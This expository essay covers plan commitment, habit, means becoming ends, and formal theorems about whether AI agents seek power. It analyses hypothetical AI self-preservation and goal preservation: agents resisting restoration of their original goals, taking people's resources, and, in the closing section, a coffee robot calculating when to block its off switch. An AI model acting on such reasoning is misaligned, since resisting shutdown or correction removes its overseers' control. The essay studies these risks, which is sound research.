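The philosopher Michael Bratman made the best-known case for sticking to plans in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). People have little time to think, and they often have to decide in advance to coordinate with others and with their own later actions. Suppose somebody decides on Monday to visit a friend on Friday. They buy a train ticket and find a neighbour to feed the cat, and the friend plans a dinner. These arrangements all depend on the visitor keeping to the decision. On Wednesday a colleague mentions a concert on Friday night. The plan already rules out the concert, so the visitor doesn't weigh it against the visit and thinks instead about which bus goes to the station.

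Bratman accepted that people who don't reconsider their plans will sometimes carry out a plan they would have dropped if they had reconsidered it. He argued that this can still be reasonable, because we should judge a person's general tendency to reconsider by how well it works over time.

Ideally, an agent would reconsider only when doing so would change its plan, but it usually can't know whether the plan would change until it has reconsidered. Rao and Georgeff's open-minded agent has this problem too. It may cancel the trip to the supermarket once the trip no longer serves a goal, but their definition doesn't specify how often the agent should check.

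Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, investigated this in a simplified version of the Tileworld, a simulated grid that AI researchers had built to test agents in changing surroundings. Holes worth points appear at random and later vanish. The agent scores by reaching a hole before it vanishes, and the world keeps changing while the agent plans its route. *Bold* agents finished each plan before reconsidering, while *cautious* agents reconsidered at every opportunity.

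Bold agents scored better when the holes came and went slowly, because cautious agents wasted time confirming plans that were still good. When the holes came and went quickly, bold agents kept walking towards holes that had already vanished, and cautious agents could outscore them. Caution helped less the longer planning took.

### How long an outdated subgoal lasts

A short calculation shows how these pressures balance. Suppose an agent reviews its plan every *T* steps and each review costs *k*. Changes that make the plan outdated happen at an average rate of λ per step, and following an outdated plan loses *L* per step. Reviews then cost *k*/*T* per step. A change is equally likely to come at any point between two reviews, so the agent follows the outdated plan for *T*/2 steps on average before it finds out. The total cost per step is about

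*C*(*T*) = *k*/*T* + λ*LT*/2

Reviewing less often makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at

*T* = √(2*k* / λ*L*)

Suppose an agent loses 1 point for each review of its plan and 1 point for each step it follows an outdated plan, and the world changes every 50 steps on average (λ = 0.02). The agent does best by reviewing its plan every ten steps. It then follows an outdated subgoal for about five steps after each change and loses a total of 0.2 points per step. If it reviewed its plan at every step, it would hardly ever be out of date, but it would lose 1.01 points per step.

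| Cost of a review | Changes per step | Best interval | Average delay after a change | Share of time out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 20 steps | 10 steps | about 5% |
| 1 | 0.02 | 10 steps | 5 steps | about 10% |
| 1 | 0.08 | 5 steps | 2.5 steps | about 20% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 step | 0.5 steps | about 1% |

An agent in a fast-changing world reacts sooner than one in a slow world, but it still spends more of its time on outdated subgoals. (The formula slightly exaggerates this, because a plan that is already out of date can't go out of date again.)

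The delay also complicates any test of context-sensitivity. An observer who watched the ten-step planner for only three steps after a change would see it carry on 70 per cent of the time, and might take this for a habit. After ten steps it would always have stopped. So *r*, the probability that an agent stops when it should, depends on how long the observer waits.

Since *L* measures only the loss to the agent's own goal, the planner has least reason to review a subgoal when continuing to pursue it does that goal little harm. Suppose the outdated subgoal is to collect more of some resource, and collecting it needlessly loses only 0.01 per step. A fresh plan stays current for 50 steps on average, so it saves at most 0.5, which is less than the agent loses by doing the review. This planner therefore does best by never reviewing the subgoal. An outsider who wanted the resource might lose far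 more than 0.01 per step, but *L* doesn't include that loss.

A signal that is easy to monitor can shorten the delay by prompting the agent to review its plan at the right moment, as the radio did. Kinny and Georgeff found that agents did better if they replanned when their target hole vanished or a nearer one appeared. But an agent has to choose in advance which signals to watch for, so one that listens for news about the supermarket may not learn that the person it is buying chocolate for has developed an allergy.

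### Choosing goals by habit

An agent may also choose what to aim for by habit and then plan carefully how to get it. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, explain why this would be useful. At any moment a person could pursue far too many goals to evaluate one by one, and remembering which goals have been rewarding in similar situations is much quicker. Their example is a journalist whose working day always has the same stages, such as talking to the editor, getting interviews and writing a draft. Getting interviews was a good goal yesterday and probably is today, but getting one with the president takes a different plan from getting one with a dissident.

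In *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, Cushman and Morris (2015) designed a game to look for this way of choosing. On each turn, a player chose between two of four options. Each option usually led to one particular stage, blue or red, so a player's choice showed which colour they were aiming for. Whatever the player chose, there was the same small chance that the game would send them to a green stage instead.

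Suppose options 1 and 3 both usually lead to blue. A player chooses option 1, lands on green and wins a good reward. A planner would ignore this reward when deciding whether to aim for blue, because green was equally likely after any choice. A simple habit would make the player choose option 1 more often but would not affect option 3, which they hadn't chosen. But Kool and colleagues report that in several experiments the reward also affected how often people chose option 3. They conclude that the reward had changed the stored value of the *goal*, reaching blue.

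An agent like this can look like a pure planner. If something blocks its usual route, it finds another, and it may be very resourceful. The mice that kept pressing a lever for a drink they no longer wanted were repeating a single action, but someone who pursues an outdated goal by habit can use all their intelligence to reach it. Flexibility about means is therefore poor evidence that an agent has checked whether the goal is still worth pursuing.

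The game shows that reward can influence people's choice of goal without going through a plan, but the players were responding to recent rewards, and nobody tested whether they would pursue a goal that had become worthless. Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024) came closer to such a test in *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*. They showed 86 people a cloud of moving coloured shapes and cued them to judge its colour, shape or direction. Each person was rewarded for 85 per cent of correct answers under one of these three rules and 15 per cent under the other two. After a six-minute break, the participants did 192 more trials, knowing they could no longer win anything.

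Participants were still slightly more accurate and about 2 per cent faster under the rule that used to be rewarded. But the researchers found no evidence that switching to the other rules had become harder, which a true habit should have caused. Because a cue always indicated which rule to use, the experiment also couldn't show whether participants would have chosen the old rule when it was no longer rewarded.

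Habit can also influence the later steps of a plan. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum* (Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues, 2016) reports that people playing a three-step game planned part of the way ahead and relied on stored, habitual values for the rest. Under time pressure, they stopped planning and used stored values throughout.

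Traditional chess programs combine planning and stored values in a similar way. They search several moves ahead and then score the resulting position, partly by adding up the values of the pieces, with a queen worth about nine pawns. Capturing a queen is only a means to checkmate, but it adds about nine pawns to the score whether or not it helps. The program may therefore take the queen and lose to a checkmate one move beyond its search.

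### When a means becomes an end

Some people keep pursuing a subgoal because they have come to want it for itself. They differ from a planner following an old plan or a habitual goal, who would agree on reflection that the subgoal had lost its point. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill observed that money is worth only what it buys, yet many people come to want it for its own sake, and their wish to have it can grow while their wish to spend it fades. Mill thought money had become part of what such a person means by happiness, and he didn't treat this as a mistake in reasoning. He thought people can come to love virtue in the same way.

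The psychologist Gordon Allport made this change central to a theory of personality. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) argues that adult motives have *functional autonomy*, meaning that they grow out of earlier motives but no longer depend on them, much as a tree no longer depends on its seed. A sailor who went to sea to earn a living becomes a rich banker and still longs for the sea. A businessman who has long had enough money works himself into ill health, and sometimes back into poverty, to carry on with his plans. The result can be admirable, as when a mother who looks after an unwanted child for fear of the neighbours comes to love the child and later stands by it despite great hardship.

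These everyday observations often have other explanations. The businessman may enjoy the excitement or the respect, in which case his work is still a means to something. Allport's laboratory evidence mostly concerns persistent actions. Rats that had learned a task when hungry often performed it when full. Rats whose ears an experimenter had irritated were still cleaning them excessively a month after the experiment began, when a microscope showed no trace of irritation. Later research offers simpler explanations for the full rats. They may have formed a habit, or they may never have learned that the food is less attractive when they are full.

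A habit and a new final goal would lead to different behaviour when the usual action stopped working. If the bank closed, a miser with only a habit of taking money there every Friday might stop saving, while one who wanted money for itself would look for another bank. Allport's student takes a compulsory course and becomes absorbed in the subject for life. The student seems to have acquired a new goal, because someone that absorbed finds new ways to study the subject long after the course ends.

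### More chocolate than anyone could eat

It is hard to prove that somebody has earned too much, since they may be saving for retirement, emergencies or their children. In *Overearning*, Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013) therefore designed an experiment in which saving was impossible, to test whether people would still give up leisure to earn more than they needed.

Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) describes an experiment in which each participant sat at a computer and listened to pleasant piano music. They could press a button to interrupt the music with a short, unpleasant noise like sawing wood, and enough presses earned a chocolate. "High earners" needed 20 presses per chocolate and "low earners" needed 120. In a second phase they could eat what they had earned, but the researchers had told them beforehand that they could not take leftovers home.

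High earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3. If they had stopped when they had enough, they could have avoided about 130 noises. Low earners earned 2.5. The researchers concluded that people work until they are tired, regardless of the rate of pay, and called this *mindless accumulation*. The rate seems to have had some influence, since high earners pressed about 215 times on average and low earners about 300, but that difference is small compared with the sixfold difference in pay.

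People may have pressed the buttons because they liked doing so, or because the laboratory made them feel that they ought to. A further experiment counts against the idea that they liked it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*, the researchers told some participants, once they had earned 12 chocolates, that they had reached their limit. These participants heard fewer noises and more music than those without a limit, and rated themselves happier.

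In another version, people earned jokes and had to read all of them within three minutes. The best number was about 6.6, because with more, the jokes went by too fast to enjoy. Participants who started straight away earned 11.3. Those who were first asked how many they wanted earned 6.9 and were happier at the end.

The question reduced the number of jokes people earned almost to the ideal, so they had probably just not thought about when to stop. If they had come to value the jokes as possessions, the question should have made little difference. Tiredness was their stop rule, and the question replaced it with a target. Having a target may matter more than knowing how much one can use. HuffPost reports that high earners in the chocolate experiment predicted, apparently before they began, that they would eat 3.75 chocolates, which was close to what they did eat. If so, they knew roughly how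 much they could use and still earned nearly three times as much.

These were short laboratory tasks with tiny rewards, and Hsee doesn't claim that the results apply directly to working life. There seems to be no independent replication. The results are at most evidence that people can overshoot a subgoal within minutes, well before a means could become an end.

### Intrinsification

Researchers in AI safety worry that an artificial agent could undergo the change that Mill and Allport described, which they call *intrinsification*. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) use the word for a failure in which an AI system adopts money, power or some other means as a lasting goal and then departs from its original goal. They credit the idea to Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. Arike and colleagues looked for early signs of intrinsification by giving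 agents a temporary goal and checking whether the agents gave it up.

Training by reward could plausibly make a subgoal outlast its reason. Suppose a system learns by running a simulated company and earns reward for keeping customers satisfied, which takes money in every training run. A system that wants money only to satisfy customers and one that also wants it for itself would behave in nearly the same way and earn nearly the same reward, so training would do little to favour the first. Their behaviour would differ noticeably only when money stopped helping the customers, which never happened in training. For much the same reason, natural selection left animals with an appetite for food rather than a wish for descendants.

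Satiety limits hunger, but the subgoal's only limit came from the goal it served. If the system starts to seek money for its own sake, the customers' satisfaction no longer sets a limit, and another limit may not replace it. The system might then seek money more persistently than an animal seeks food.

### Would cheaper planning help?

Optimists can reply that all these failures result from limits on thinking. People and animals keep to old plans and stored values because thinking is slow and tiring for them. As planning takes less time and effort, an agent can check its subgoals more often, and eventually it should behave like the ideal planner.

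This reply is largely right about commitment. If a review takes a hundredth of the resources, the best planner in the earlier example reacts ten times sooner and follows an outdated subgoal for about half a step instead of five. The planner that never reviewed its collecting, because carrying on lost it only 0.01 per step, would now review it every ten steps. The reply is weaker if the agent also becomes more powerful. If it gets a hundred times more done per step, and an outdated plan therefore loses it a hundred times as much per step, it reacts a hundred times sooner than it did originally, but each change still loses it as much as before. Faster reviews also protect only the agent's own goal. People in the way of an outdated subgoal benefit when the agent drops it, but they may be just as much in the way of its new plan.

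When planning takes less effort, agents should also choose goals less by habit. A chess program that searches deeper finds more of the checkmates that would make capturing a queen worthless. An agent can also discover that its current goal no longer serves its purpose without comparing every possible goal. People seem to plan more when planning brings them more reward. Kool and colleagues describe an experiment in which people planned more when rewards were five times as large, but only in a version of the task where planning earned more. They predict that higher stakes would also reduce habitual goal selection, but they describe no test of this.

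But an agent has to decide when to plan, and that decision can itself be a habit. Working out the benefit of planning from scratch every time would use up the effort the agent was trying to save. Kool and colleagues therefore suggest that the brain learns from experience how useful planning has been. Held et al. (2025) found evidence for such learning in a game with two starting points. People whose game kept returning to the same start could do well by repeating whatever had just been rewarded, and they planned less in a later test than people whose starts had alternated. An agent that has spent a long time in a stable world may likewise have learned not to review its goals, and making planning easier would not help until it learned that reviewing them was useful. Designers could avoid this by building in regular reviews. Even then, an agent with a very long horizon would probably have to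 rely on a stored value for resources it might use decades later, because it could not plan that far ahead in detail.

The reply fails once a means has become an end. In the earlier formula, a subgoal's worth depends on how much it adds to *A*, the degree to which the agent expects to achieve its final goal. If money is now part of the final goal, more money raises *A* directly, and an agent that calculates perfectly will keep earning whenever it gains more than it gives up. More thought will make it better at accumulating money. A person may still change course after reflection, because they also want health or friends and can see what they are giving up for the money. An agent with no competing goal would have no such reason to change course.

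Foresight could help before the change is complete. According to Bostrom, most agents have reason to keep their present final goals. A planner that cares only about its customers, and foresees that it may come to love money, therefore has a reason to prevent this, since its future self would serve the customers less well. To do so, it would have to detect and correct changes in its own motives. If it fails and comes to love money, the same reasoning gives it a reason to resist anyone who tries to restore its original goal.

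## How often more resources help a randomly chosen goal

An agent that has come to love money will keep collecting it. Pessimists expect agents with other goals to behave in much the same way. This requires *q*, the share of moments at which an agent would do better to stop seeking resources, to be small for most goals. Alexander Turner thought the 2019 debate should have been about how probable this is, and he later proved a theorem about it.

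### Shuffling the rewards

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent's surroundings as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, the actions the agent can take in each, and the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A *reward function* represents the agent's final goal by giving each state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state.

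A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each state. To compare policies, the agent adds up the rewards it expects from each, multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. The optimal policy has the highest total. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps late counts as 0.81. When γ is near 0, only the next step matters, and when γ is 1, only the average reward in the long run does.

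Suppose a robot stands in a corridor. The door on its left leads to a hall with one room, A, and the door on its right leads to a hall with two rooms, B and C. The robot will stay permanently in whichever room it enters, and only the rooms have rewards. If the rewards are 5, 2 and 1, with one in each room, they can be arranged in six ways. The left door is best in the two cases where A gets the 5, and the right door is best in the other four.

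Turner and colleagues define "most" reward functions by taking any reward function and shuffling its numbers among the states in every possible way. A claim holds for most reward functions if, whichever one they start from, the claim is true for at least as many of the shuffled versions as it is false for. In the proof, whenever the left door is best, exchanging the rewards of A and B makes the right door best, so the left door can't be best in more of the shuffled versions than the right door.

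The swap assumes a symmetry in which the right-hand side contains a copy of everything the robot could do on the left, with the same timing. Turner and colleagues say this assumption is hard to satisfy. It is much easier to satisfy when γ is 1, because then only the places where the robot can end up matter, not how long it takes to get there.

The result for γ = 1 is the one that applies to switching a machine off. Being off is a state that leads only to itself. If the agent could also come to rest in other states, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid being off. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who dies ends up on one final screen, while one who stays alive can still reach thousands of situations. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up, strengthens the claim for one small environment from at least half of the shuffled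 reward functions to at least three-quarters. It adds that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

The proof does not depend on death being bad. By the same theorem, a robot that can rest anywhere in a room will tend not to stay forever at its exact centre, because some other spot is better for most reward functions. The only difference is that the robot can pass through the centre on its way somewhere else, but cannot leave shutdown.

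### More power, but a worse choice

Turner and colleagues also give a number for how much power a state confers, which they write in capitals. It measures how well an agent could do from that state onwards, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s* now, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. *V*(*s*, γ) is the highest total the agent could collect starting from *s*, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and γ is 1, a state from which the agent can reach only one final outcome has a POWER of 1/2. POWER rises to 2/3 with two reachable outcomes and 3/4 with three.

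An action that leads to more POWER is not always better. In one example, an agent can go to a state with access to three final outcomes or to a state with access to only two of them. The first state has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but going there is a detour if the agent wants either of the two shared outcomes, so it is optimal for only a third of goals.

### What delay and entry costs do

The swap shows that at least as many goals favor the side with more options as favor the other side, but it doesn't show how large the difference is or what happens if the options take longer to reach. In a small numerical example, an agent can either *settle*, which brings a single outcome at once, or *prepare*, which brings a choice of three outcomes one step later. Each outcome's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

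The best of three such values is 3/4 on average, and the agent multiplies it by γ because it comes a step later. The chance that the settled outcome is worth less than some number between 0 and 1 is simply that number. So preparing is best with probability

*P* = 0.75γ

Preparing first is better for 75 per cent of goals at γ = 1 and 60 per cent at γ = 0.8. Below γ = 2/3, settling is better for most goals. A long enough delay has the same effect even when the agent is patient. At γ = 0.9, three steps of preparation are still worthwhile for 55 per cent of goals, but four are worthwhile for slightly less than half. At γ = 0.99, it takes 41 steps for the share to fall below half.

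This is consistent with the theorem, because the delay breaks the symmetry: the three outcomes no longer include a copy of the single outcome with the same timing. The calculation also assumes that the agent gets no reward while it prepares, whereas in Turner and colleagues' models every state has its own reward. If the preparing state's reward is random too, and the final outcomes last forever, preparing is best with probability 0.5 + 0.25γ, which never falls below half. How often preparing is best therefore depends heavily on what the agent forgoes while it gathers resources.

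Now suppose there is no discounting (γ = 1), but preparing has an entry cost *c*, in the same units as the outcomes. Preparing is then best with probability

*P* = 3/4 − *c* + *c*⁴/4

The last term allows for goals whose best outcome of the three is worth less than *c*, the penalty for preparing. Settling is already better for these goals, so raising *c* further doesn't change which option is better. The probability that preparing is better is 0.55 at *c* = 0.2 and 0.45 at *c* = 0.3, so a penalty of about a quarter of the whole range of values is enough to make settling better for most goals.

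A larger choice makes preparing more attractive, but only up to a point:

| Outcomes to choose from | No delay or cost | γ = 0.6 | *c* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 40% | 38% |
| 3 | 75% | 45% | 45% |
| 9 | 90% | 54% | 60% |
| 99 | 99% | 59% | 69% |

Even if the agent could choose from a million outcomes, the figures in the last two columns would not exceed 60 and 70 per cent. So for at least 30 per cent of goals, an agent that has to give up 0.3 does better by settling. Adding options can make *q* very small only if the agent gives up very little to get them.

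### Regions the agent does not care about

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask whether an agent would take resources from a part of the world it is indifferent to. They analyze such an agent instead of counting goals.

Their model, which Thorstad (2024) sets out in detail in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, divides the universe into regions. The agent values the state of each region separately and adds up the results. At every step it decides where to spend its resources and what to do in each region. Some courses of action, which Thorstad calls "cheap lunches", return at least the resources that the agent put in.

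An agent loses nothing by taking a cheap lunch in a region it doesn't care about. If it could use the resources gained elsewhere, every optimal plan takes resources from that region in some way. An agent that cares a little about the region will still take its resources if they are worth more elsewhere than the most that any change in the region could matter to it.

In a toy universe made of bits, an agent gains a unit of energy by scrambling a 1 and uses a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with 1s in some regions counting more than others. Suppose each 1 counts for 1 in the region where people live and for 3 in another region. Scrambling a 1 where people live loses 1 but provides the energy to create a 1 worth 3 in the other region, so the agent continues until it runs out of 1s to scramble or 0s to replace.

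Thorstad replies that the agent's designer presumably sets the weights, and that the theorems give no reason to think the human region would get a low weight. With the weights reversed, the same agent would take resources from elsewhere and spend them where people live. Benson-Tilsen and Soares are not reassured, since a region full of 1s is probably not what its inhabitants want. But that worry depends on a claim about human preferences that their theorems do not establish.

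The definition of a cheap lunch also assumes that taking resources yields more than it uses up. If people defend their resources, that may be false, and then the theorems no longer apply. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that anyone who expects an indifferent machine to leave people alone has to argue that taking what people have would use up more than it is worth. That is fair for a truly indifferent machine, but the argument includes no estimate of how many machines would be indifferent, or of how often taking people's resources would yield a net gain.

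### Gallow's random desires

Gallow also draws goals at random, but without assuming any symmetry in the agent's surroundings. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, that assigns a number to every way the world could turn out. These numbers are assumed to be independent of one another, to have the same average for every outcome, and to be as likely to fall above that average as below it by any given amount. Given any two options in a single decision, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one.

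With three or more options, some can still be more likely than others to be the best. Gallow finds that options that leave less to chance are more likely to be best, at least if the randomly chosen values of the results follow a bell curve. An option with many possible results tends to have a value near the average, because good and bad results cancel out. An option with one certain result is more likely to be extremely good or extremely bad, so it is more often the best. In Gallow's illustration, three options have chances of 38, 33 and 29 per cent of being the best.

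Sia also tends to keep its present desires. Suppose it will later choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*, and changing its desires would make it choose *a*. If it keeps its desires, it gets whichever prize it now prefers. Gallow lets Sia care about the change of desires itself, so there are three outcomes to compare: *a* with the old desires, *b* with the old desires, and *a* with the new ones. If all three values come from the same distribution, keeping its desires gives Sia the best outcome two times in three.

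Finally, Sia is biased towards options that lead to more choices later. If it can take one prize today or wait to choose among others, waiting is best unless today's prize is better than all the others. With ten prizes in total, waiting is best nine times in ten.

Gallow thinks these biases fall well short of what Bostrom's argument needs. An option can be more likely than each alternative and still be unlikely. Asked for a number between one and a billion, people are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but few will say either. Getting smarter and inventing new technology have unpredictable results, so a bias against leaving things to chance counts slightly against both of these means on Bostrom's list. Sia would not necessarily have more choices in a world without people, because other agents force it to make many decisions.

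The bias towards later choices can favour risking death over staying safe. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same offer again. Most plans start with at least one round of roulette, so Sia will probably play. This result depends on Gallow treating survival after three rounds as a different outcome from survival after none, with its own random value. An agent that cared only about staying alive would take the safe option at once.

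### Whole plans and first moves

In an online discussion of the argument, a commenter objected that comparing whole plans is a poor guide to how most good plans begin. Suppose Sia has a million turns. It can make a million small changes to the world, or improve its technology first and then make 999,999 large ones. Any one plan of the first kind may be as likely to beat any one plan of the second kind as to lose to it. But nearly all the best plans could still begin with improving technology.

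A smaller example shows when this happens. An agent starts at 0 on a number line and has ten turns to get as near as it can to a target, which is equally likely to be any whole number from −90 to 90. Each turn, it can stay put or move one place in either direction. Or it can spend the first turn getting a tool that makes every later move ten places long. It has the same number of choices per turn either way, so Gallow's bias towards more choices does not apply. The tool gets it nearer to 150 of the 181 possible targets. Small steps get it nearer to 18, and the other 13 are ties.

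The objection succeeds here, but not for every kind of random goal. The tool helps here because most targets are far away and getting close has some value. If each position instead had an independent value, as in Gallow's model, being near the best one would have no particular value. The tool would then have no advantage, because of the 37 positions the agent can reach, 16 require the tool, 18 require small steps, and three can be reached either way.

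Gallow and the commenter disagree more about what goals are like than about logic. An agent that wants to move something a long way, or make a great deal of something, can use better tools. But if goals assign values to outcomes with no pattern, a tool that produces bigger changes helps with some goals and hinders others.

### Which positions have more power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney looks for results that hold with fewer assumptions about goals. An agent's position gives it a set of *lotteries*, the ways it could distribute probability over final outcomes. An agent with more power can bring about a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney defines "wider" in four ways, then asks which of two positions a random agent would choose. The agent chooses whatever has the highest expected value. Its goal could be anything except complete indifference,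 and goals that assign the same values to the outcomes in a different order must be equally probable.

| Definition of more power | What the stronger position offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the weaker one offers, and others | Chooses it more often than not |
| Interiority | Room to improve on all those lotteries in every direction | Always chooses it |
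| Permuted inclusion | As for inclusion, once the outcomes swap labels | Chooses it at least as often as the other |
| Permuted interiority | As for interiority, once the outcomes swap labels | Chooses it more often than not |

Survival meets the inclusion condition fairly well, because an agent that stays alive can do nothing and get much the same results as if it had died. Money meets the interiority condition to the extent that it raises the agent's chance of succeeding at anything it might try. But Tarsney accepts that real choices rarely meet either condition, because almost every action rules out some option that another action would have left open.

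Permuted inclusion allows outcome labels to be swapped, so the comparison covers more cases, such as when one position gives control over apples and another gives the same control over pears, plus something more. But swapping labels also weakens the prediction. Suppose an agent can go up, for a 1/2 chance of outcome 1, a 1/3 chance of outcome 2 and a 1/6 chance of outcome 3. If it goes down, it can choose between two lotteries, both of which give outcome 2 a higher chance and outcome 1 a lower one, and leave outcome 3 at 1/6. Going down gives the agent more power by permuted inclusion, but it will go down only if it prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1, which is true half the time.

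Many positions can't be ranked without some knowledge of the goal. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome's chance to 3/12, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 does better in the first position, where its expected value is 1 rather than 0.92. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 does better in the second, where its expected value is 0.25 rather than 0.11.

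Neither position is more powerful in a way that would let us predict what an unknown agent will do. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions could let us predict this. POWER has the same limitation, because it ranks every pair of states only after someone has chosen which goals to average over.

Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception. No position can be better for any goal, whether the agent is easy or hard to please. Real agents won't achieve that, but Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. An agent that values its best outcome at 1 and failure at 0 would gamble on absolute power if the chance of success exceeded the value it could otherwise expect. An agent that could otherwise expect 0.3 would need a chance above 30 per cent, while a coffee robot already 99 per cent sure to deliver would need one above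 99 per cent.

The exception therefore covers agents with a good chance of enormous power and much to gain from it. Tarsney thinks the theorems may predict little in a world of many strong rivals, where no agent can hope for anything close to absolute power and trying to get it is dangerous. One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. If very deferential friends order a pizza together, each has absolute power over the toppings, because the others will agree to anything. Conflict arises when agents want different things and none will give way.

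### From shuffled goals to trained ones

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) raises three objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorem to argue that AI will disempower humanity. That conclusion requires agents to pursue power, not merely to find it useful. One objection is that the theorem is about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and an agent could do both in order to save the whales. Turner and colleagues do suggest that agents with γ close to 1 would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but only as a conjecture.

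Another objection is that the theorem seems to allow an absurdly easy remedy. Designers could replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland, where the agent can only count sheep in different ways and can never leave. If the agent can rest in 97 states in Dreamland and three outside it, then with random values and no discounting, the best state is in Dreamland 97 per cent of the time. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would go there willingly.

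A sensible agent would presumably see little difference between one way of counting sheep and another. If all 97 states have the same value, they count as one option against three others, and the share falls to 25 per cent. The result therefore depends on which outcomes the agent regards as different, which is part of its goal. Defenders of the theorem can argue that the outside world contains more outcomes worth distinguishing, but they would then be relying on knowledge of what agents are likely to want, which the shuffling was supposed to make unnecessary.

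The most important objection for forecasting is that an agent acts on its own goal, not on shuffled versions of it. Thorstad gives the example of someone who could help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values the first at 1 and the second at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a goal that favours robbery, but that does not show that this person came close to being a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would not bring them any closer. Likewise, the number of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown is weak evidence about an AI system unless its training could easily have produced those functions.

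This is a strong point, but it does not show that trained goals are safer than random ones, because training could make resource-seeking goals more common than a random draw would. Thorstad mentions an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests, so training had apparently led it to seek keys for their own sake. Thorstad answers that such examples involve very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions much better. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer sooner, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The model could recognise a terrible plan, but a reply to a hypothetical question is limited evidence of how a system would act while pursuing a goal.

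Turner has become a harsher critic than most. In a note added in May 2023 to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an online post about the theorem, Turner calls the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner's reason is that the post gives a very unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. The theorem treats reward as what an agent pursues, but in practice reward is a signal that changes a system during training, and the system may end up pursuing something else. The theorem also assumes that the agent acts optimally and can observe everything relevant, which Turner and colleagues say is seldom true of real systems.

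The proof still holds. If outcomes matter to an agent in different ways, if it gives up little by waiting, and if we know nothing about its goal, then keeping its options open is the better bet. But the 75 per cent in the example with three outcomes is a share of evenly shuffled goals, so it predicts what trained agents will do only if training chooses goals in a similar way. Tarsney's exception is more robust because it does not depend on counting outcomes. If an agent had a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, that power would be useful for almost any goal the agent did not already expect to achieve, unless taking power would itself defeat the goal, as it would if the agent wanted people to govern themselves.

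## When a long-horizon goal stops calling for more resources

AI systems won't get their goals from a random draw, so it helps to look at goals people might actually give them. Much depends on how far ahead the goal reaches and how soon extra resources stop helping.

### One cup, three cups, a hundred

Until now the coffee robot has had one cup to deliver. Suppose it has several, each worth 1, and that before each delivery there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off for good. It can block the switch at the start, which removes the danger but costs it the equivalent of 0.05 cups. Without the block, it has a 99 per cent chance of delivering the first cup, a 0.99² chance of delivering the second, and so on. It can therefore expect to deliver

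0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ

of its *n* cups. With the block, it delivers them all.

| Cups to deliver | Expected without the block | Gain from blocking | Gain minus the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 2.94 | 0.06 | +0.01 |
| 10 | 9.47 | 0.53 | +0.48 |
| 100 | 62.8 | 37.2 | +37.2 |
| 1,000 | 99.0 | 901 | +901 |

A robot blocks the switch if it has three or more cups of coffee to deliver, but not if it has one or two. Its only goal in either case is to deliver coffee, and it calculates in the same way. The gain from blocking the switch grows much faster than the number of cups, because an early switch-off loses all the remaining cups.

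LeCun's prediction that self-preservation disappears after delivery still holds in a modified form. If the robot has to renew the block before every delivery, at a loss of 0.05 cups each time, it renews the block only while being switched off would lose it more than five cups. With a hundred cups to deliver, it protects itself for the first 95 and lets its owner switch it off during the last five.

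Impatience has much the same effect as a short list. Suppose the robot has an endless supply of orders, spends the effort of blocking only once, and multiplies the value of each cup by a discount factor for every cup before it. With a discount factor of 0.5, blocking gains it only 0.04 cups, so it doesn't bother. The gain is 0.92 cups at 0.9 and about 50 at 0.99. But an impatient agent that has started to expand will not necessarily stop later. Bostrom points out that an agent that discounts the resources it could collect in 100 million years also discounts the effort of collecting them, so the two compare about the same as before.

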